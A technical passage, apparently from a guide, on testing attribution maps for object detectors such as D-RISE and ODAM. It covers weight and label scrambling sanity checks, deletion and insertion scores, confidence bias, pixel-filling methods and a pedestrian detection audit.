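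Suppose only the kerb differs between the image and the reference, and its contrast runs from 0 in the reference to 1 in the image. As the contrast increases, detector A's score rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7, while detector B's rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at half contrast, then falls to 0.7. A complete method must attribute 0.2 to the kerb for both detectors, even though fading the kerb slightly in the image lowers A's score and raises B's.

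Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any attribution value and any behaviour close to the image, there is a model that has both. A test that uses only the attribution therefore can't tell such models apart better than random guessing. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces these models, only that they exist. It also doesn't directly cover ODAM or D-RISE, which don't satisfy completeness, but neither method has a guarantee of its own.

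*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. When features are strongly correlated, as pedestrians and pavements are, equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change from one model to the next, so no ranking can be both faithful and stable and still put every pair of features in order. A team that retrains its detector therefore needs new maps, because the new version may have the same AP as the old one but rely more on the kerb.

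### What to do with two conflicting maps

Suppose an ODAM map shows almost nothing on the kerb and a D-RISE map shows a lot. The engineer should first check that both maps explain the same part of the same detection, taken from the same list of outputs. Zhao and Chan combine ODAM's maps for the class score and the box coordinates by taking the highest value at each location. Comparing D-RISE with this combined map is fairer than comparing it with the class map alone. Alternatively, D-RISE can use the class score of the best-overlapping box as the weight, which brings it closer to ODAM's class map.

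The next step is to process and measure both maps the same way, by subtracting the background level from the D-RISE map, blurring the finer map to the resolution of the coarser one, and using the same outline, margin and rule for negative values. If the disagreement disappears, it came from differences in processing or measurement.

If it doesn't, comparing rankings is more informative than comparing amounts. The engineer can divide the image into a few regions, such as the pedestrian, the kerb, the nearest car and the sky, and rank them in each map by mean value per pixel, since totals would favour large regions. Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change this ranking. It also helps to repeat D-RISE with new masks and to take ODAM maps from a second layer. If D-RISE's two maps differ from each other as much as they differ from ODAM's, the disagreement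 between the methods may be only noise.

If two maps still conflict after all this, they imply different behaviour from the detector, and the engineer can settle the disagreement by changing the image. If the kerb matters, replacing it with plain road should lower the pedestrian's score more than replacing an equally large patch that both maps rank low. Dreyer and colleagues did this kind of check on an image where YOLOv6 seemed to rely partly on a nearby dog to detect a frisbee. After they painted out the dog, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee.

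The engineer should repeat the edit with the pedestrian partly hidden. The kerb may not affect the detection when the whole person is visible, but it may decide the outcome when a parked car covers the legs. ODAM could easily miss that dependence because it responds to small changes in the complete image. D-RISE is more likely to reveal it because each mask hides about half of the image.

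## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

Two detectors of the same design can find pedestrians in different ways, one by their legs and the other by the pavement. This difference lies entirely in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A map that would look the same with any weights can't show an engineer which of the two detectors a car is using. Some well-known methods produce maps that change little when the weights change, and viewers can easily miss this because the maps look sensible.

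*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in an image. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some attribution maps. On a street photograph it would outline the pedestrian, and a viewer could take the outline as proof that the network had used the person. To catch maps that mislead in this way, the paper proposed one test that scrambles the network's weights and another that scrambles the labels the network learns from.

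### Scrambling the weights

The weight test compares a map from the trained network with a map of the same image from a copy with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first, until the whole network was random. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest unchanged. Their models were image classifiers, the largest of which was Inception v3.

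Randomizing the model's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, but the positive and negative values had swapped. The rank correlation between the signed maps, which compares the order of their pixels, fell to zero almost immediately. With the signs removed, the maps still looked alike, because the method multiplies a gradient by the pixel values and so carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. With a black reference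 image, a white kerb on a dark road could therefore stand out even if the detector ignored it.

Edges can also appear without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. On a uniform patch of road, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active units changes, and so does the gradient, even if the weights are random.

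If an attribution map stays the same when the model's weights are scrambled, engineers can't use it to diagnose what the model learned. The map may still reflect the architecture, since even an untrained network responds to some structure in an image, but that doesn't help them find a shortcut.

### Scrambling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network on them. The network could fit these labels only by memorising individual images. It reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

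A method that shows what a network learned from its labels should give different maps for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels. If maps of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in this test too. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, which a viewer might well have accepted as an explanation.

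### When the test images cause the failure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of these failures come from the images rather than the method. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. The map for a trained network should highlight it, and the map for a random network may too, in which case the two maps would be similar and both correct.

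Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a feature that a random network wouldn't single out. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Its maps also differed between the two networks when the task was to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. Yona and Greenfeld judged these results from example maps rather than similarity scores, but the differences were plain.

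So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights in some situations. But a map that fails on an engineer's own images still can't distinguish the trained detector from a random one, whatever the cause. The reply matters more for choosing the images. A lone pedestrian on an empty road is a poor test, since almost any map will highlight the person. In scenes with several people, parked cars and a visible kerb, the maps for the trained and scrambled detectors can differ more.

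### How much change is enough

Later work has mostly been about how to scramble a network and how to measure the change. A common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. It multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for the pattern:

pattern term = (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that pure noise has a covariance of about zero, so a method that outputs random dots would get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain why they did so well in 2018.

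Binder and colleagues also showed why a correct map may change only a little. Scrambling the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and strongly active features there tend to keep contributing to the output. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When they scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34 classifier, many of its class scores stayed close to their old values, so an accurate map should have stayed similar. They concluded that the test can show whether scrambling has an effect, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

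Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recommended scrambling from the first layer upwards, or comparing maps only after scrambling everything. They proposed two new versions of the test. One averages maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The other measures how much the map's entropy ξ, a measure of how evenly its values are spread, rises when the network becomes random:

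score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

With the entropy version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result. All ten methods changed at least somewhat, so they all passed when the test was treated as yes/no, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. Even a random map didn't always rank last. Whether guided backpropagation passes therefore depends on how much change the tester requires, which is a good reason to set that threshold in advance.

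The result of a scrambling test can depend on which layers are scrambled. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a masking method on a network's internal representations of images. Scrambling successive layers cumulatively from the top reduced the rank correlation with the original map to 0.02, while scrambling only the last of those layers left it at 0.92. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026), maps from a variant of LRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after scrambling the last three layers of a classifier. Those maps therefore can't show what the three layers learned, although, given Binder and colleagues' argument, this doesn't prove the maps wrong.

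*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a problem with RISE that matters for D-RISE, which is based on it. After the paper's classifiers had been fully scrambled, their RISE maps still had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the originals, although the order of the patches had changed. The constant background level in such maps could produce this. Suppose two maps have a value of 1 everywhere except in a region covering 2% of the image, where the value is 2. Even if the two regions don't overlap, the cosine similarity is 1.04 / 1.06 = 0.98. Subtracting the background first reduces it to 0.

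### The tests on three detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied both tests to detectors. The weight test covered Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, designs from 2015 to 2020, all trained on COCO. They made maps for both the class score and the box coordinates, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each (SmoothGrad). They scrambled the weights starting from the last layers and working backwards, and examined 15 randomly chosen COCO images.

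Their main result is a visual score for the map from the fully scrambled detector. The map gains a point for each of six conditions it meets and loses a point for each it doesn't. The conditions are that it doesn't look like the output of an edge detector, doesn't highlight only the target object, highlights more than one object, has a different texture from the trained map, is free of artefacts such as grids, and has a different range of values. Meeting at least one condition earns an extra point, so the maximum is 7.

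| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SSD lost points because its scrambled maps still traced the edges of things other than the target person. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. They explain part of this difference by noting that guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. On that detector, guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient, so the score of 7 doesn't show that it works well on newer detectors.

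Faster R-CNN's low score with guided backpropagation comes largely from a checkerboard pattern in the maps that persisted after scrambling. Checkerboards often arise when a network's filters overlap unevenly. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others fall under only one. The gradient then tends to be stronger on alternate pixels regardless of the weights.

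The grid also inflated the SSIM between the trained and scrambled maps. Its centre moved across the image during scrambling, but the two grids were still similar enough to raise the score. SSIM can therefore be too low because of noise or too high because of a repeated artefact.

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used an SSD with a VGG16 backbone that finds marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons, in sonar images. They trained a second copy with random class labels and random noise added to the box coordinates, until its mAP on the training images reached 80%. The maps from the two detectors differed in the features they highlighted, in texture and in strength, and none of the four methods failed the test. However, only the texture and strength changed for some objects.

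A difference in strength between two maps is weak evidence that they depend on the trained model. In the examples for smoothed integrated gradients, the highest values from the two detectors differed by about thirteen orders of magnitude, evidently because one detector's score had almost no gradient. That difference would count as a change even if both maps had the same shape. Changing the labels and boxes together also makes it impossible to tell which of them altered the maps.

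The paper's conclusions are inconsistent. According to the results section, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to the captions, Faster R-CNN fails it. The conclusion states that SSD's maps are insensitive to scrambling and that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but the label test used only SSD, so EfficientDet-D0 has no label result. The scoring system may have contributed to the confusion, because Padmanabhan and colleagues treat the extra point as a sign of passing, even though a map can earn it by meeting one of six conditions, for a total score of −3.

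The scores are also subjective, and each entry records only what most of the 15 examples showed. Even if all 15 had clearly passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and attribute this to computing time. The study provides good evidence that artefacts can survive scrambling in a detector, but weak evidence about which detectors are easier to explain.

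### The checks on D-RISE and VX-CODE

The D-RISE paper devotes one paragraph to the weight test. Petsiuk and colleagues report that scrambling the weights produced "unintelligible saliency maps", but they give no numbers, sample size or scrambling order.

The result is believable, because D-RISE is unlikely to fail the way guided backpropagation does. Its masks are random and don't depend on the photograph, so the image can affect the map only through the detector's output. But in methods that use superpixels, even a random ranking gives a map with recognisable outlines. For D-MFPP or Visual Precision Search, the engineer should therefore compare the order of the superpixels, not the look of the maps.

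Yamauchi and colleagues tested VX-CODE on 100 COCO detections by DETR. After they scrambled the weights, the rank correlation with the original maps was −0.028 for maps made by adding patches and −0.014 for maps made by removing them. SSIM was 0.144 and 0.312, respectively. The near-zero correlations suggest that little of the original ranking survived on average. The higher SSIM for removal maps doesn't necessarily contradict this, because any blank patches that two maps share have an SSIM of 1. However, they show only one example, don't specify which layers they scrambled, and report no label test.

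### Running the test on one's own detector

An engineer can run the weight test on any detector whose weights they can replace. They choose the method, layer, smoothing, images and pass rule before making any maps. About 100 detections per class is reasonable, because if none fails, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that sensitivity varied between classes, so pedestrians and vehicles need separate results.

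The engineer should next make several fully scrambled copies of the detector, say five, each with different random weights. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends multiple runs in case two maps are similar by accident. The engineer should also reset the stored averages in any normalisation layers and check that the scrambled copies don't produce blank maps, which would make the comparison meaningless.

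A detector with scrambled weights will no longer output the original detection, so the engineer has to specify what to explain. A gradient method should explain the same output value as before, for the same grid location and reference box, or for the same slot in a transformer. In a two-stage detector, the second stage should receive the original region. D-RISE can keep the original box and class as its target, as it would for a missed object.

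The class score and the left, top, right and bottom coordinates each need a separate map and test result, because a map of the class score may depend on the trained weights while a map of the left coordinate mostly traces outlines in the photograph. With D-RISE, the engineer can weight the masks by class score to get a class map, or by IoU alone to get a map of the whole box.

The test should compare maps in the form the engineer will use. If the context score will count only positive values, the test should too, because a method such as integrated gradients can pass when signed values are compared even though its unsigned map still shows the photograph. D-RISE maps need their background level subtracted before the comparison.

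Detectors need an extra control. A gradient map for one detection tends to centre on that detection's location even with random weights, because central pixels have more paths to the output. Two maps can therefore be similar just because both are centred on the same place. To measure this effect, the engineer can crop each map to a window twice the width and height of the box, resize the windows to a common size, and also compare maps of different detections. The table gives an example pass rule based on the median rank correlation. Its limits are illustrative and should suit the method and planned use.

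| Maps compared | What the correlation measures | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, same detection, made twice | How repeatable the method is | At least 0.8 |
| Trained and scrambled, same detection | How much survives scrambling | At most 0.4 |
| Trained and scrambled, different detections | Similarity due to centring alone | No more than 0.1 below the second row |

If the second figure is well above the third, details of the photograph are affecting the map regardless of training. For methods with no random element, the first comparison can use two copies of the image with slight noise. The overlap between the two maps' highest-ranked 10% of pixels is a useful second measure, especially when a ReLU has set most of the map to zero.

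The context score is also worth calculating for the scrambled copies. If the trained detector's score is 0.30 and the scrambled copies average 0.32, the attribution may lie on the pedestrian mainly because of the architecture. The trained detector's low score would then be poor evidence that it had learned to use the person.

Making two sets of D-RISE maps from the trained detector and one set from each of five scrambled copies takes 35,000 detector runs per image. At the speed Petsiuk and colleagues reported for YOLOv3, that is about eight minutes per image, or about 14 hours for a hundred images. Gradient methods take far less time.

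The label test takes more compute because it requires training a second detector, though a small subset of the data may be enough if the detector can memorise it. Shuffling class labels has no effect when there is only one class, as in a pedestrian detector. The engineer can instead swap the sets of boxes between images, so that the boxes no longer match the people. With several classes, it is better to shuffle labels and boxes in separate experiments.

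### Why a pass is not enough

A method that fails these tests on the relevant images can't show what the detector learned there. Passing doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

EigenCAM could easily pass the weight test, because randomizing the network's weights would normally change the activations it maps. But it gives the same map for every detection in an image.

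A map can also depend on the weights but leave out the shortcut. Suppose a detector relies on both a pedestrian's legs and a camera logo in the corner of the frame, and the engineer uses G-CAME, which fades out everything far from the object. Scrambling the weights may change the pattern on the legs enough for the map to pass the test, even though the logo would be missing from the map both before and after scrambling.

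## Scoring a map by deleting and inserting pixels

A map that passes the weight test can still rank the wrong regions highest. An engineer can check the ranking by blanking out pixels, starting with those the map ranks most important, and measuring how soon the detection disappears. If the map ranks a pedestrian's legs highest but the detector still finds the pedestrian without them, either the map is wrong or the detector can use other evidence.

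The deletion and insertion scores in the earlier comparisons come from this check and its reverse. Both scores also depend on things unrelated to the map, including how strong the original detection was.

### From a ranking to a score

Let R(q) be the detector's response after removing the fraction q of the pixels that the map ranks highest. Petsiuk and colleagues define the response with the same similarity s that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, taking the candidate j that best matches the target t:

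R(q) = maxⱼ s(t, j)

deletion score = area under R(q) from q = 0 to q = 1

The insertion score is the area under the matching curve for an image that starts blank and regains its pixels in the same order.

The response has to take the position of the box into account. Andres and colleagues compared two versions of the deletion metric. One takes the highest score of any box with the right class, while their own D-Deletion counts only boxes that overlap the target by more than a set IoU. In photographs of several identical batteries, D-RISE maps of single batteries scored 0.621 by class alone and 0.031 by D-Deletion. The class-only response stayed high because the other batteries were still visible, as other pedestrians would be in a street.

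The workshop images never contain more than one robot gripper, yet the gripper's maps scored 0.278 when detections were matched by class alone and 0.006 under D-Deletion. Partly blanking the images must have made the detector report grippers in the wrong place, or draw boxes that fitted the real one badly.

The pedestrian and kerb from the masking example show what the two scores can detect. Suppose the two regions are the same size. For both detectors, the response is 0.72 with both regions visible, 0.05 with only the kerb and 0.03 with neither. With only the pedestrian, it is 0.70 for the detector that hardly uses the kerb and 0.20 for the one that needs it.

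| Detector | Region ranked first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly uses the kerb | Pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Hardly uses the kerb | Kerb | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Needs the kerb | Pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Needs the kerb | Kerb | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Both scores are correctly better for the map that ranks the pedestrian first. But that map's deletion score is 0.21 for both detectors, even though one of them fails without the kerb. Removing the pedestrian ends the detection immediately, so the curve doesn't measure the effect of removing only the kerb. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a detector can work without the object's surroundings. The insertion score falls from 0.54 to 0.29, but a bad map could cause a similar fall.

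### The published scores for D-RISE and ODAM

The table gives the scores from the D-RISE and ODAM papers, both for COCO images. Zhao and Chan report theirs as percentages.

| Detector | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | D-RISE | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |
| YOLOv3 | Plain gradients | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
| YOLOv3 | Grad-CAM | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |
| FCOS | ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 |
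| FCOS | D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 |
| FCOS | Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 |

On YOLOv3, D-RISE beat plain gradients by only 0.0024 on deletion but by 0.106 on insertion. The deletion gap may be small partly because nearly every map destroys the detection quickly, which would bunch the scores together. To give a score of 0.044, a response that started at 0.9 and fell in a straight line would have to reach zero with about 10% of the pixels deleted. The comparison also favours D-RISE, because the gradient maps explained only the class probability, while the response includes the box and the objectness too.

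On FCOS, ODAM and D-RISE get nearly the same deletion score, although ODAM places far more of its attribution inside the object's box. An engineer therefore can't use the deletion score to decide which of the two context scores to believe. Nguyen (2025) even lists D-RISE and ODAM among methods that produce similar outputs by different means, which is hard to reconcile with their localisation scores.

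Scores from different papers aren't comparable. D-RISE gets 0.044 in one of these papers and 73 out of 100 in the other. The two papers use different detectors and measure different responses. Zhao and Chan tracked the confidence score, and they replaced deleted pixels with random values. Papers can also differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a higher deletion score is better there.

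### Strong detections get worse deletion scores

A deletion score is the area under the response curve, so it depends on where the curve starts. Suppose two maps are equally good, and each response falls in a straight line to zero as pixels are deleted. If the detections start at 0.9 and 0.3, the scores are 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 and 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. Lower is better, so the weaker detection's map seems three times as faithful. Insertion has the opposite bias, because higher is better and the same areas favour the stronger detection.

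A confidence cut-off distorts the scores further. If the software discards every box below 0.7, the response that started at 0.9 drops to zero once 22% of the pixels are deleted, and its score falls from 0.45 to 0.18. Andres and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7, which may partly explain their low figures.

Dividing each curve by its starting value would give both maps 0.5. This works for strong detections but not for very weak ones. If the response starts at 0.02 and random variation moves it by 0.01, the corrected score can change by half.

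### An audit of pedestrian detections

In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) measured this effect on real traffic footage. The audit used one fixed detector, YOLOv8s trained on COCO, and two datasets filmed from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. For each dataset, Florez-Zela sorted correctly detected pedestrians into three equal groups by confidence before making any maps, then drew 100 from each group. The confidence cut-off was only 0.001, to keep weak detections in the study.

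The maps and scores covered a crop around each pedestrian, about three times the width and height of the bounding box. D-RISE used 2,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid and ran five times with different random masks. EigenCAM, which ignores the target detection, was the comparison method. The response was IoU × confidence. Deletion turned pixels black over 25 steps.

According to the text, deletion stopped at half of the crop, but the table of settings gives 30%. Florez-Zela divides the area under the response curve by the range covered, so a response that fell linearly from 0.9 to zero over the whole crop would score 0.68 with the 50% limit and 0.77 with the 30% limit. Anyone repeating the work who can't determine the limit from the code should report both versions. Comparisons within the audit are safer because the settings were the same for both datasets and both methods.

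The table shows D-RISE's average scores. Strength is the response on the crop before any deletion. The last column divides one average by the other as a rough correction.

| Dataset | Confidence group | Strength | Deletion score | Score / strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
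| JAAD | Middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

Deletion scores rise with the detector's confidence, which, taken at face value, suggests that its most confident detections have the least faithful maps. In JAAD, the score is four times as high in the top group as in the bottom one. Most of this trend disappears in the last column. Across individual detections, the rank correlation between strength and deletion score was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. The correlation for EigenCAM was nearly the same, at 0.74, so the problem lies in the score, not in D-RISE.

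Florez-Zela then grouped detections into five bins by strength and compared the two datasets within each bin. In the three bins between 0.2 and 0.8, PIE's deletion scores were higher by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. These differences are large relative to D-RISE's overall average of 0.112, and they remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lowest and highest bins showed no clear difference, but they held few detections.

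The audit interprets the gap as a difference in how faithful the maps are. PIE's pedestrians may also be harder to delete. A person clearly visible from head to foot leaves the detector more evidence to use as pixels are removed, so the response falls slowly whatever the order. EigenCAM's scores differed by similar amounts in two of the same bins (0.040 and 0.061), which hints at a cause in the images, although those gaps could be chance. Deleting pixels in random order on the same detections would have helped separate the two explanations. Florez-Zela also names pedestrian size, occlusion and lighting as possible influences.

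The comparison between methods is much more reliable. Across 600 detections, D-RISE averaged 0.112 and EigenCAM 0.350. Each pair of maps explains the same detection in the same crop, so detection strength can't account for the difference.

The crops exclude any cue more than one box width or height away, and they also changed the detections. In PIE's low group, every pedestrian had a confidence below 0.284 in the full frame, yet the average response on the crops was 0.338, even after multiplying by the IoU. The detector's confidence in these pedestrians was evidently higher on average in the crops, so it may also have been using different evidence.

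### Images unlike the training data

A street image with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images the detector was trained on. If the detection fails, the deleted pixels may have contained evidence the detector needed, or the detector may be reacting to the black patches. A patch over the kerb could therefore lower a pedestrian's score even if the kerb is irrelevant, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the detector uses the kerb as a shortcut.

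Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their classifier was right on 76.7% of intact test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because the images looked unfamiliar to it.

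Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how much accuracy drops. In a simulation with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, they tested a ranking that put the useless inputs first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it fell only once the informative inputs began to be removed. On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.

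ROAR takes a lot of computation, since five deletion levels with five training runs each require training 25 networks for a single attribution method. It is also poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because it tests a different network from the one in the car. Suppose a detector relies on kerbs and the engineer removes the kerbs from all the training images. A new detector trained on those images can learn to use legs instead and be just as accurate, which would make the kerb seem unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't evaluate the original model, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is gone.

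### Filling the holes

The shape of a hole can also give the answer away. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and deleting those pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can read the answer from the hole, so the good map gets a bad score. They express this with mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

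I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the correct class, M is the shape of the hole and x′ is the image after filling. The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the shape is known. The second term is what the shape itself reveals. The third offsets the second, but it vanishes if the fill makes the hole easy to see, as a reserved colour does. The hole's shape may also reveal the class in an ordinary deletion test, because deleting a pedestrian with a sharp map leaves a black silhouette that still looks like a person.

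ROAD ("remove and debias") fills each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed pixels hard to detect. Attribution methods then rank much the same whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. ROAD also skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels can restore scattered gaps but not the middle of a large blob. This bias is a problem for a shortcut test because a blurry map spreads attribution from a pedestrian's shoes onto the kerb.

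Other fills involve similar compromises. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces pixels with a heavily blurred copy of the image to keep it closer to a natural photograph, but blurring hides less than a solid colour. An inpainting model could fill the hole with a convincing street, but if the hole covers only a person's legs, the model may well paint them back in.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans to test how much the fill matters. Besides three fixed fills, they tried attention masking, which removes patches from the network's attention calculation instead of painting over them. The table gives deletion scores for some of the attribution methods they tested. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, and HiResCAM multiplies each gradient by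 the activation at its own location.

| Order of deletion | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, a random order scored almost as well as the best map and slightly better than HiResCAM. With attention masking, all three maps were clearly better than random. An engineer who had used only the black fill might have dismissed informative maps.

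The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and there were only 116 scans, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models. The effect of the fill is harder to dismiss. Attention masking isn't available for most detectors. YOLO models from before the recent attention-based versions have no image patches to drop, and in DETR a convolutional network mixes neighbouring pixels before the attention begins.

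No method of filling in removed pixels has replaced the others. In November 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues still reported deletion and insertion scores, but warned that the model has never seen masked images.

### High scores for the wrong reason

A method can also get a high insertion score by finding pixels that trigger the right output but aren't the evidence the network normally uses. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built maps by directly maximising the insertion score of image classifiers. On ResNet50, these maps had an insertion score of 0.849, against 0.480 for RISE, but their deletion score of 0.207 was the worst of the methods compared.

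To see where the high score came from, they found the internal channels that mattered most for the original prediction and switched them off. The optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, compared with 36 to 46% for the established methods. They also ran the optimisation on completely black images, where it created patterns that made six classifiers report the requested class for 93 to 100% of the targets.

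These experiments covered only classifiers. For detectors, greedy searches such as VX-CODE and Visual Precision Search also optimise something close to the insertion score. But they work on whole patches or superpixels, which leaves far less room for such tricks than adjusting single pixels does.

Deletion and insertion can disagree even without optimisation. In Zhang and McMillan's four comparisons, integrated gradients had the best deletion score three times and the worst insertion score every time. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepFaith* that measures of faithfulness often conflict. They prove that one map would be best on ten such measures at once if a map exists whose values predict the effect of removing any set of regions.

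A perfect map may not exist when cues can replace one another. Suppose a detector needs the head or the legs, and also the kerb or the lane marking. Removing the head and legs ends the detection, and so does removing the kerb and marking. Removing the head and kerb does no harm, and nor does removing the legs and marking. A perfect map would have to give each harmful pair a higher total than each harmless pair. But the two harmful pairs contain the same four regions as the two harmless ones, so their combined totals are equal, and no values can satisfy the condition.

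Deletion and insertion can't validate a context score because they use only the order of the regions. Guo and colleagues also cover measures that use the map's values. One such measure hides many random sets of regions and correlates each set's total attribution with the drop in the response.

### Settings to fix before the test

The engineer should choose the following settings before seeing any scores, and report them with the results.

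- Fill value: use at least two, such as the average colour and ROAD's estimate from neighbouring pixels. If the better map changes with the fill, the test hasn't shown which one is better.
- Step size: the small pedestrian in the earlier examples fills only 0.43% of the frame, so a step of 1.8% could remove the whole person at once. Steps of about 0.05% at the start would show which parts matter. The largest fraction deleted also belongs in the report.
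- Crop: use the full frame for distant cues. With a crop, report the response before deletion on both the crop and the full frame, since a large difference means that the crop has changed the detection.
- Matched strength: compare two maps of the same detection where possible. To compare detectors, datasets or confidence groups, match the detections by their starting response and keep the low-confidence candidates.
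- Random-order baseline: shuffle patches of the same size as those in the map, because scattered single pixels damage an image differently. It is also worth deleting outwards from the centre of the box. A map that does no better than this has shown little beyond the object's location.
- Mask seeds: repeat D-RISE with about five sets of random masks and report the spread. Andres and colleagues give D-Deletion scores of both 0.034 and 0.043 for D-RISE with 5,000 masks on the same seven battery images. They don't explain the difference, but it is about as large as many of the gaps between methods.

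## Checking maps against planted shortcuts and edited images

Deletion and insertion test a map without our knowing what evidence the detector uses. The object's outline can't serve as ground truth either, since the detector may also use the background.

Engineers can test an attribution method against a known cue by planting an artificial one in the training data and checking whether the maps highlight it. They can also test the detector that will go into the car by editing a suspected cue out of test images and seeing whether the detections change.

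### What a planted cue can and can't show

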